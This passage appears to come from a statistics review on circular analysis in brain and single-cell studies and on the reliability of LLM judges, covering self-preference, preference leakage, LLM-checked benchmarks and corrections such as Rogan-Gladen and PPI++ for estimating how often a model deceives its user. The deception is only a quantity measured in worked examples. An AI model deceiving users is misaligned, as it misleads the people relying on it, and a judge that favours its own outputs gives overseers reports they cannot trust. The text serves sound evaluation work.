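The same analysis did equally well on random numbers. The researchers had split the data too late, after selecting points that happened to show the same chance pattern in both halves. When they selected the points using separate data, accuracy for the task fell to chance, so that finding was false. Accuracy for the object type fell to about 75%, so that finding was real but exaggerated.

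Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of the 134 brain-scan studies that five leading journals published in 2008. They don't think all 57 were wrong in their main claims, since the distortion may often be small or affect only a side result. Rubinov (2023) describes a related problem, in which studies present existing knowledge as a new discovery, and estimates in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* that it affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade.

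Grouping neurons by their activity can cause the same problem. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find that a treatment has no overall effect on a set of neurons, then split the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons appear to become more active, but some were quiet only by chance when first measured, so their activity would probably have risen without the treatment.

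Biologists repeat the median split on a larger scale when they sort cells into clusters by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters. *ClusterDE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated cells of a single type and had Seurat, a popular program, divide them into two clusters. Every gene that Seurat reported as different was a false discovery, whichever of five statistical tests it used. An expert and a language model asked to name those clusters would both get a convincing list of genes for two cell types that don't exist, and they might agree on the names.

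Double dipping can also hide a real effect. *Robust identification of perturbed cell types in single-cell RNA-seq data* presents a method for measuring how much a disease or other condition changes each type of cell. If the change is large, clustering may put the healthy and diseased cells of one type into different clusters, so neither cluster contains both kinds to compare. In a simulation, the measured change shrank toward zero as the number of clusters grew.

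### Splitting the data and simulating a null case

The usual remedy is to form the groups with one part of the data and test them with another, but not every split works. In the median example, if the researcher finds the median of 100 of the 200 numbers and uses it to sort the other 100, t is still about 13, because the sorting depends on the numbers under test. The researcher needs to measure each item twice, sort the items by the first measurement and test the second. Kriegeskorte and colleagues could do this because a scanner records each point in the brain many times.

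Reading a cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell, so there is no second measurement. Count splitting creates a substitute. The data record how many molecules from each gene a cell contained. For each molecule, the software tosses a coin to decide which of two tables to put it in, so a count of 10 might become 6 and 4. The researcher clusters the cells using one table and tests the genes using the other. The two counts are independent if the original counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. More generally,

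covariance of the two counts = ¼ × (variance − mean)

If a gene has a mean count of 10 and a variance of 30 within one cell type, its counts in the two tables have a covariance of 5 and a correlation of 0.5. A cell with an unusually high count in one table therefore tends to have a high count in the other, so the test is partly circular again.

Other ways of splitting allow for extra variance, but they require the researcher to know how much a gene varies within each cell type. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, point out that this requires knowing the cell types, which the clustering was supposed to find. The variance across all the cells is too large because it includes the differences between types. Using it makes the two parts of the data negatively correlated within each type, so if the clustering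 wrongly splits one type in two, the test may still find differences. Song and colleagues add that earlier checks of count splitting assumed that genes vary independently, although real genes tend to rise and fall together. When they used count splitting on simulated cells, 68% to 100% of the discoveries from two of the statistical tests were false, against a target of 5%.

Song and colleagues' method, ClusterDE, instead simulates cells of a single type as a null case, matching the real data's averages, variances and correlations between genes. It then runs the whole analysis, including the clustering, on both the real and simulated cells, and subtracts each gene's simulated score from its real one. A difference that the clustering created should appear in both and roughly cancel out.

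Song and colleagues tried this on five cell lines, each a uniform population that should not divide into types. Existing methods reported thousands of differing genes, while ClusterDE reported none in 22 of 25 combinations of cell line and statistical test. It did worse on the simulated cells with two of the five tests, where 16% and 28% of its discoveries were false. The method also depends on the simulation accurately representing one cell type. If cells of one type can be resting or active, someone has to decide whether that difference should count. The researcher can at least inspect the simulated cells to see what the method assumed.

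### Judges that cannot answer the question

Splitting the items doesn't help if the shared source is a model's knowledge. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model acting as a judge can recognize a correct answer to a question that it gets wrong itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 of the questions, with reference answers, and the other 40 were math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered every question, human experts marked the answers, and five of the models then acted as judges. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (kappa) when it chose between a correct and an incorrect answer.

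| Reference answer shown to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Showing GPT-4o its own answer made it worse at judging other answers to questions it had got wrong, presumably because it compared them with its own mistake. Those questions may also be harder for anyone to mark. But showing it a human-written answer instead restored most of the agreement, so the main problem was that GPT-4o didn't know the right answer. A judge's average agreement can hide this weakness, which is greatest on the hard questions that developers most need for comparing strong models.

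A model can write the reference answer, as long as the answer is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its answers worked nearly as well as human references across all five judges (kappa was 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.69 with human ones). Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with human answers that the researchers had edited to contain a mistake. MT-Bench supplies reference answers written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

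Their own test also has a shared source. The finance experts could see the human reference answers when they marked the models' answers, so a judge with the same references would tend to agree with the experts even where a reference was wrong. This probably explains little of the improvement, because the professionals had checked the references. A second set of experts could settle the question by marking the answers without seeing the references.

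The study also measured self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own answers. On average, the judges accepted wrong answers more often when they had written them, and the gap was largest when they had no reference answer or used their own. This may reflect ignorance more than favoritism, because all of a judge's own wrong answers are to questions it got wrong, while other models' wrong answers include some to questions it can answer. A fairer test would compare the two only on questions the judge got wrong.

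### Judges related to the training data

A judge may also favor a model that learned from its writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. For each student, the researchers calculated how far its own teacher's verdicts exceeded the average of two judges:

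excess = (win rate from its teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

If GPT-4o picks its own student as the winner in 60% of comparisons and Gemini picks that student in 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure exceeds it by 20%. The preference leakage score is the average of this excess for the two students in a pair. The table shows the scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, using judges with closer and more distant relationships to the teachers.

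| Relation between the judge and the teacher | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

The score rose steadily with the share of the student's training data that came from the teacher, with no threshold below which the problem disappeared. But the score was close to zero for the students of GPT-4o and Llama (−0.1% and 1.7% for two kinds of student), even though each judge had been a teacher.

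That is only partly reassuring, because the score compares judges with each other, not with people. If GPT-4o and Llama favor the same style of writing, they may both overrate students that use it and still get a score of zero. A high score also doesn't show which judge is further from human opinion.

Style seems to cause much of the bias. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping the content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. It did not depend on the judges recognizing their students' answers, which they did only about as often as chance, though a small classifier trained to tell three students apart identified the writer of an answer 82% of the time.

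Li and colleagues found that changing GPT-4's prompt didn't reduce its bias toward related students on a set of human-labeled comparisons, but adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced it from 17.8 to 7.3. The evidence for an effect on public leaderboards is weaker. Three Vicuna models, which are related to GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes.

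Most companies don't disclose their training data, so researchers often can't tell whether a judge is related to the model it is judging. They can still use judges from several companies and check whether the judges favor different models.

### Language models as checkers of a benchmark

Circularity can also enter when a language model checks the labels of a benchmark that will test other language models. Tang and Qu (2026) studied grammar benchmarks built from minimal pairs in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one labeled acceptable and the other unacceptable. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Native speakers don't always agree with the labels, so benchmark builders have people check them, which is slow and expensive.

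The researchers used 348 English sentence pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12. They counted a pair as doubtful if no more than half of the people chose the sentence labeled acceptable, which happened with 19 English pairs and 112 French ones. Three language models then chose the better sentence in every pair. The table compares the models with small groups of people on the English pairs, using the remaining people's answers as the reference.

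| Checker | Agreement with the majority | Doubtful pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 17% |
| Majority of the three models | 94.9% | 11% |

The models agreed with the majority more often than five people did, but found far fewer of the doubtful pairs. Approving every label without reading it would also have given about 95% agreement. The models came closer to people on the French pairs. They found 38% to 46% of the doubtful ones, and one person found 50%.

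When the models rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, they found more doubtful pairs but also flagged more good ones. They flagged between 5% and 23% of the pairs that at least three-quarters of people supported. The comparison is imprecise because there were only 19 doubtful English pairs. Tang and Qu had planned in advance to test whether the best model was worse than three people at finding doubtful pairs while avoiding false alarms. The model scored lower, but the difference could have been due to chance.

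There is stronger evidence that the models' false alarms were not random. Tang and Qu tested ten smaller language models on the pairs that people supported. These models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the pairs flagged by Gemini's ratings than on the accepted ones. Accuracy was also lower on flagged pairs for all 70 combinations of checker and tested model. For example, 92% of the Quebec speakers preferred a sentence with "copinages" to the same sentence with the English loanword "plugs". Six of the seven checkers flagged that pair, and only two of the ten tested models preferred the "copinages" sentence.

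Deleting the flagged pairs therefore makes the benchmark easier. It raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of random pairs. In French, the filter removed 426 pairs, of which only 85 were doubtful, and missed 27 other doubtful pairs. All ten models scored higher on this version than on one filtered by people, by 3.4 points on average.

People also tend to flag pairs that are hard for models. In a separate comparison, the gap was 13.7 points for pairs flagged by one person and 21.7 for pairs flagged by a majority of three. The gap with Gemini's ratings was between these, at 19.5, so part of the effect comes from the pairs themselves. But when the checkers chose between the two sentences, the gap was 27 to 32 points, which suggests that the checkers share some errors with the tested models. Tang and Qu think this may be because both learned from similar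 text, but their data can't establish that.

They repeated the test in Dutch after fixing every step in advance. The gap was 13.4 points, but deleting the flagged pairs raised accuracy by only 1.6 points more than random deletion. Model filtering inflated scores relative to human filtering in French, but not in Dutch or English. Filtering barely changed the ranking of the ten models, so it is a bigger problem for someone measuring how well models have mastered grammar than for someone choosing between them.

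Tang and Qu recommend sending the flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them. Someone should also check a random sample of the accepted pairs, because most of the doubtful English pairs had been accepted.

### When a shared source is harmless

The parts of nearly every test have something in common, even if it's only a language or a research team. What they share is harmless if it couldn't produce the result when the labels are wrong. For example, selecting a brain region by its anatomy can't create a difference in its activity.

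Arguments of this kind can fail in subtle ways. Suppose that researchers select points in the brain with high average activity across conditions A and B, then test whether A and B differ. If they have less data for B, this selection favors B even though it seems neutral. The measurements for B are noisier, so more points are selected because of a chance high reading in B than in A. Kriegeskorte and colleagues show that this biases the comparison toward B. Running the whole analysis on random data is a good way to catch such mistakes.

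Researchers can also work out what would have to be true for the shared source to matter, then test whether it is true. *Alpha/beta power decreases track the fidelity of stimulus-specific information* selected brain regions where scans carried information about what a person had seen or heard, then tested whether this information was related to the strength of certain brain waves. The selection could inflate the relationship only if the brain waves carried the same information, and a separate test found moderate evidence that they didn't. The argument is sound, but moderate evidence leaves some doubt.

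The simplest way to check an LLM judge is to replace it with another. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used a DeepSeek model as its judge. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged 3,000 of the same responses without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts, and the two agreed on 91.6% of them. One of the researchers labeled all 252 responses on which the judges disagreed and 252 on which they agreed, without knowing either verdict or which compressed model had written the response. After weighting for how common each group was, the human labels matched DeepSeek's 91.4% of the time and Claude's 90.0%. Rescoring every compressed model with Claude didn't change the study's conclusions.

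Labeling responses where the judges agreed was worth the effort because it revealed disagreements that replacing the judge could not have. The published figures imply that the researcher disagreed with both judges on about 5% of all responses, which is more than half of DeepSeek's apparent errors. These disagreements would change the study's conclusions only if they were more common for some compressed models than for others.

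When researchers can't separate the sources or show that sharing them is harmless, Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest publishing the result as a last resort, but marking it as biased in both the figure and the text.

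## Correcting a result with a small human-labelled sample

Researchers often care more about an overall figure, such as the share of transcripts in which a model deceives its user, than about any single label. They can correct that figure without finding out which labels are wrong, by having people label a random sample of the items and estimating how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. If nobody can supply human labels, researchers have to estimate the error rates from disagreement among labelers, and any mistakes the labelers share carry over into the corrected figure.

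### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The simplest method dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of a screening test. Collecting the prevalence terms in the earlier equation for a labeler's flagged share gives

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first term is the share that the judge would flag if no transcript were deceptive. The bracket at the end is J from the three-labeler calculation. Subtracting the first term and dividing by J leaves

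prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, and flags 30% of transcripts as deceptive. The corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.75, or 26.7%. The raw figure is too high because the judge's false alarms outnumber the deceptive transcripts it misses. The two kinds of error cancel only when 40% of transcripts are deceptive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that every imperfect judge has such a balance point, and that raw figures are too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above.

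If the same judge flags 11% of transcripts, the corrected rate is 0.01 / 0.75, or 1.3%. But if its specificity is really 89%, the corrected rate is zero, and at 88% it is −1.4%. A negative rate means the judge flagged fewer transcripts than its estimated false-alarm rate alone would produce.

Negative rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models were in a catalog. For one catalog, the paper estimated the judge's specificity from only three labeled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

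### Why rare behaviors need so many labels

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of a corrected rate:

variance = [F(1 − F) / n + (1 − p)² × C(1 − C) / m₀ + p² × S(1 − S) / m₁] / J²

Here F is the share of the n transcripts that the judge flagged, p is the corrected rate, C is the judge's specificity and S is its sensitivity. People labeled m₀ transcripts as honest and m₁ as deceptive. The first term is usually tiny because a judge can read thousands of transcripts cheaply. When deception is rare, p² is close to zero, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity.

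Suppose the judge that flagged 11% of transcripts had read 10,000 of them, and people had labeled 100 honest and 100 deceptive ones. The 95% confidence interval around the corrected rate of 1.3% would run from zero to about 9%. Narrowing the margin of error to half a percentage point would take about 24,000 labeled honest transcripts, even if the judge read an unlimited number. People could reach the same precision without using the judge by labeling about 2,000 randomly chosen transcripts.

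Lee and colleagues worked out when this correction beats using the human labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate on positive and negative items, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to help at all. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps only if the true share of positive items is between 17% and 83%. They also checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

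The number of mistakes in the labeled sample matters as much as the sample's size. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs drawn from different reviewers of a paper were similar, and corrected its totals over 65,704 pairs. In the labeled sample, GPT-5.4 was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%. If GPT-5.4 called 9% of all pairs similar, the corrected rate would be about 7%, but the true rate could be close to zero, because false positives alone could account for the 9%.

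The researchers accounted for this by recalculating the result 10,000 times with randomly redrawn papers and error rates. This method works less well if the labeled sample contains no mistakes, because every redraw then gives the judge an error rate of zero. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary mistake to each class before calculating the interval.

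### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. Instead, it measures how far the judge's total is off in the labeled sample, and shifts the overall total by that amount:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all items + (human rate − judge's rate) in the sample

Suppose people label 300 random transcripts and find 80 deceptive ones. The judge flags 68 of those and 22 honest ones, or 90 in all. The judge therefore flags 30% of the sample, while people label 26.7% of it deceptive, so the correction is −3.3 percentage points. If the judge also flags 30% of all the transcripts, the corrected rate is 26.7%, the same as before.

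Plain PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone when the judge is poor. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all items − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for the invented judge, assuming human labels on 300 randomly chosen items and unlimited judge verdicts.

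| Method | True rate 26.7% | True rate 1.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.0 points | ±1.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±4.8 points | ±4.5 points |
| Plain PPI | ±3.8 points | ±3.4 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±3.5 points | ±1.2 points |

The margins for the rarer behavior are rough, because 300 transcripts would include only about four deceptive ones. But the judge is clearly of little use for this behavior, and two of the three corrections do much worse than ignoring the judge. Rogan-Gladen does badly partly because it uses the sample only to estimate error rates and ignores how many of the sampled transcripts were deceptive. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan-Gladen for yes-or-no labels.

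Rogan-Gladen works better when the labeled sample comes from a different batch. Suppose the researcher reuses the 300 labels for a new batch of transcripts, and the judge flags 11% of that batch. PPI subtracts the same 3.3 points and gives 7.7%, while Rogan-Gladen gives 1.3%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, 1.3% is right. PPI's correction was right for the first batch, but the balance of false alarms and misses depends on how common deception is.

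*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found a similar trade-off for judges that give a score instead of a yes or no. Using a labeled sample to convert the scores to probabilities gave intervals nine times narrower than Rogan-Gladen's. But when 30% or 70% of the labeled sample was positive, compared with about 51% of the test items, the result was off by 14 percentage points, while Rogan-Gladen stayed within one point. So PPI++ seems the better default when people can label a random sample of the items under study. Rogan-Gladen is for labels that come from a different set of items, and it relies on the judge making mistakes at the same rates on both sets.

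### Comparing two models

That reliance is risky when the items are answers from two different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers, so the true gap in accuracy was known. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

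| Estimate | Biology | Math |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the correction with shared error rates made this much worse. The formula shows why. If both models have the same error rates, everything cancels in the comparison except

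corrected difference = raw difference / J

An imperfect judge has a J below 1, so the correction always enlarges the raw difference. It reverses the sign only if the judge is worse than chance. Here the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33.

PPI++ estimated the direction of the lead correctly but overstated its size about threefold, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. When the judge is this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labeled sample, so the overestimate may be due to which questions happened to be in that sample.

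Fiedler recommends that researchers publish the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims if J is low or differs between the models. This would have caught the biology failure but not the math one, where the difference in J could have been due to chance and the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear but false lead. Labelling a separate sample for each model is safer but doubles the cost. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that also lets the judge's error rates vary between kinds of output.

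### Certifying that failures are rare

A developer may only need good evidence that a model's failure rate is below some limit, rather than an exact figure. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. It assumes that the model is unsafe unless there is strong evidence that it is safe, and aims to keep the chance of passing an unsafe model at about 5%.

The test first translates the limit into the judge's terms. Suppose that the limit is 10% and the judge is the invented one from before. If exactly 10% of transcripts were deceptive, it would flag 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 17.5%. The test then lowers this threshold to allow for chance, including uncertainty in the judge's error rates:

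threshold = T − 1.645 × √(T(1 − T) / n + L² × S(1 − S) / m₁ + (1 − L)² × C(1 − C) / m₀)

Here L is the limit, T is the translated limit, and the other letters mean the same as before. With 10,000 judged transcripts and 300 human labels, 30 of them marking deception, the threshold is about 14.5%. Correcting 14.5% for the judge's errors gives 6%, so a model needs a failure rate of around 6% to have an even chance of passing a 10% limit. A test on the 300 human labels alone would pass a model with a measured rate of about 7%, so using the judge makes certification harder in this example.

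When the judge was accurate, however, Feng and colleagues found that the test passed more of the safe models than human labels alone did, in trials on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers. Tests based on PPI usually did better still. Feng and colleagues' main argument for their method is that it shows what is wrong with a judge, so that a developer can choose a better one. They also warn against using the same labels to choose a judge and then to correct it.

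According to the paper's abstract, the method controls false passes for any sample size, but the theorem includes an error term that shrinks only as the samples grow. The approximation is least reliable for very small labeled samples and for rare failures. This is a serious limitation because developers will often want to certify against rare failures.

### A limit on the savings

PPI++ more than halved the number of human labels needed for the common behavior in the earlier table but saved almost none for the rare one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a general limit that explains the difference. If a judge is no more accurate at grading a model's outputs than the model is at the task, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

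The proof covers yes-or-no verdicts, a random labeled sample, and any method that gives the right answer on average whatever mistakes the judge makes. Its first step shows that the judge's verdicts can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The second step shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right no more often than the model succeeds. The multiplier is then at most two, even with unlimited verdicts.

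Suppose that a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of the answers correctly. In the best case, the judge marks all 100 wrong answers as wrong, and its 100 mistakes are all correct answers that it marks wrong. Only half of the 200 answers it marks wrong are then actually wrong. In this case, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

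For a safety test, the model's "success" rate is the share of its outputs that are safe. In the example where 1.3% of transcripts are deceptive, the model is honest 98.7% of the time and the judge is right about 90% of the time, so the limit applies and PPI++ makes 300 labels worth about 325. When 26.7% of transcripts are deceptive, the model is honest only 73.3% of the time, which is less often than the judge is right, so the limit doesn't apply and 300 labels are worth about 630. A judge therefore has to be extremely accurate to save many labels on a model that rarely misbehaves.

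Dorner and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on exam questions and chatbot answers. The multiplier stayed below two, and often far below, except when strong models judged a much weaker one. Stronger judges don't remove the limit, because the models they judge improve as well. The limit matters less for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the multiplier can reach four.

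Reusing a judge's known error rates on a new model, without collecting new human labels, would save more than half of the labels. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only methods that assume nothing about the judge's errors on the new model. Reuse assumes that the error rates stay the same, and Fiedler's biology result shows what can happen when they don't.

### Conclusions that depend on the labeling model

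Researchers often use labels to compare groups, and mistakes in the labels can create a false difference or hide a real one. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens in social science. They took 37 labeling tasks from published datasets and wrote 2,361 questions that a researcher might ask, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They answered each question with human labels and again with labels from 18 language models, which were given five to seven prompts per task.

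GPT-4o was among the best of these models. When the human labels showed no significant difference, its labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% and reversed it 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for the two situations, for an overall risk of 31%. For the smallest models the risk was 50%, about the same as for random labels.

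Some of these changes are minor, since a result that moves from just below the usual 5% significance threshold to just above it counts as a wrong conclusion. The error rate approached 70% near that threshold, but errors were also common for clear-cut results. The models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

A researcher could often get a preferred answer by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the questions where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. These figures describe what a dishonest researcher could do, not what usually happens. Each question had at least 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. A researcher choosing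 from only the seven best models could still get a false positive for 70% of the questions.

On one task, labels that scored 96% on a standard measure of accuracy still led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time. A high overall accuracy can hide differences in error rates between groups. If a model wrongly labels 5% of Labour sentences and 10% of Conservative ones as right-wing, it creates a gap of up to five points between parties that don't differ. Correcting both parties with the same error rates would widen the gap, as it did for Gemma and Qwen.

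Baumann and colleagues found no link between this risk and how well human labelers agreed. This is only weak evidence that no link exists, because they had removed the texts on which people disagreed, so agreement was perfect on many tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from 64 prompts and found that most of the models it tested gave more varied labels on texts that people disagreed about. The choice of prompt may therefore matter most for texts that have no single right label.

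Human labels protected against false positives better than careful prompting did. With 100 human labels and no model, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when researchers added model labels without a correction. Two correction methods related to PPI also reduced false positives, in one case to the intended 5%. However, the rate at which they missed real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than with uncorrected labels. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

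This seems to conflict with the theory, in which a well-chosen weight never does worse than human labels alone. One possible reason is that the methods have to estimate the weight from the same few labels. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the model and prompts before seeing any results, and report every combination they tried.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Suppose that 20% of transcripts are deceptive, but people miss one in five of these because the lies are subtle, so the rate based on human labels is 16%. A perfect judge flags 20%. Compared with the human labels, it appears to have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 80 / 84, or 95.2%, because the lies that people missed count as its false alarms. The Rogan-Gladen correction then changes the judge's correct figure of 20% to (0.20 − 0.048) / 0.952,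 or 16%, and PPI gives the same wrong answer.

Human labellers can also miss the judge's mistakes. In the study of recommendations, the labelling form showed them the judge's verdict. If this led them to accept some of its errors, the correction would be too small.

Feng and colleagues therefore say that their test certifies a model only relative to the human labels, including any biases in them. The confidence intervals don't cover this kind of error. In the example with subtle lies, labeling more transcripts the same way would only narrow the interval around 16%.
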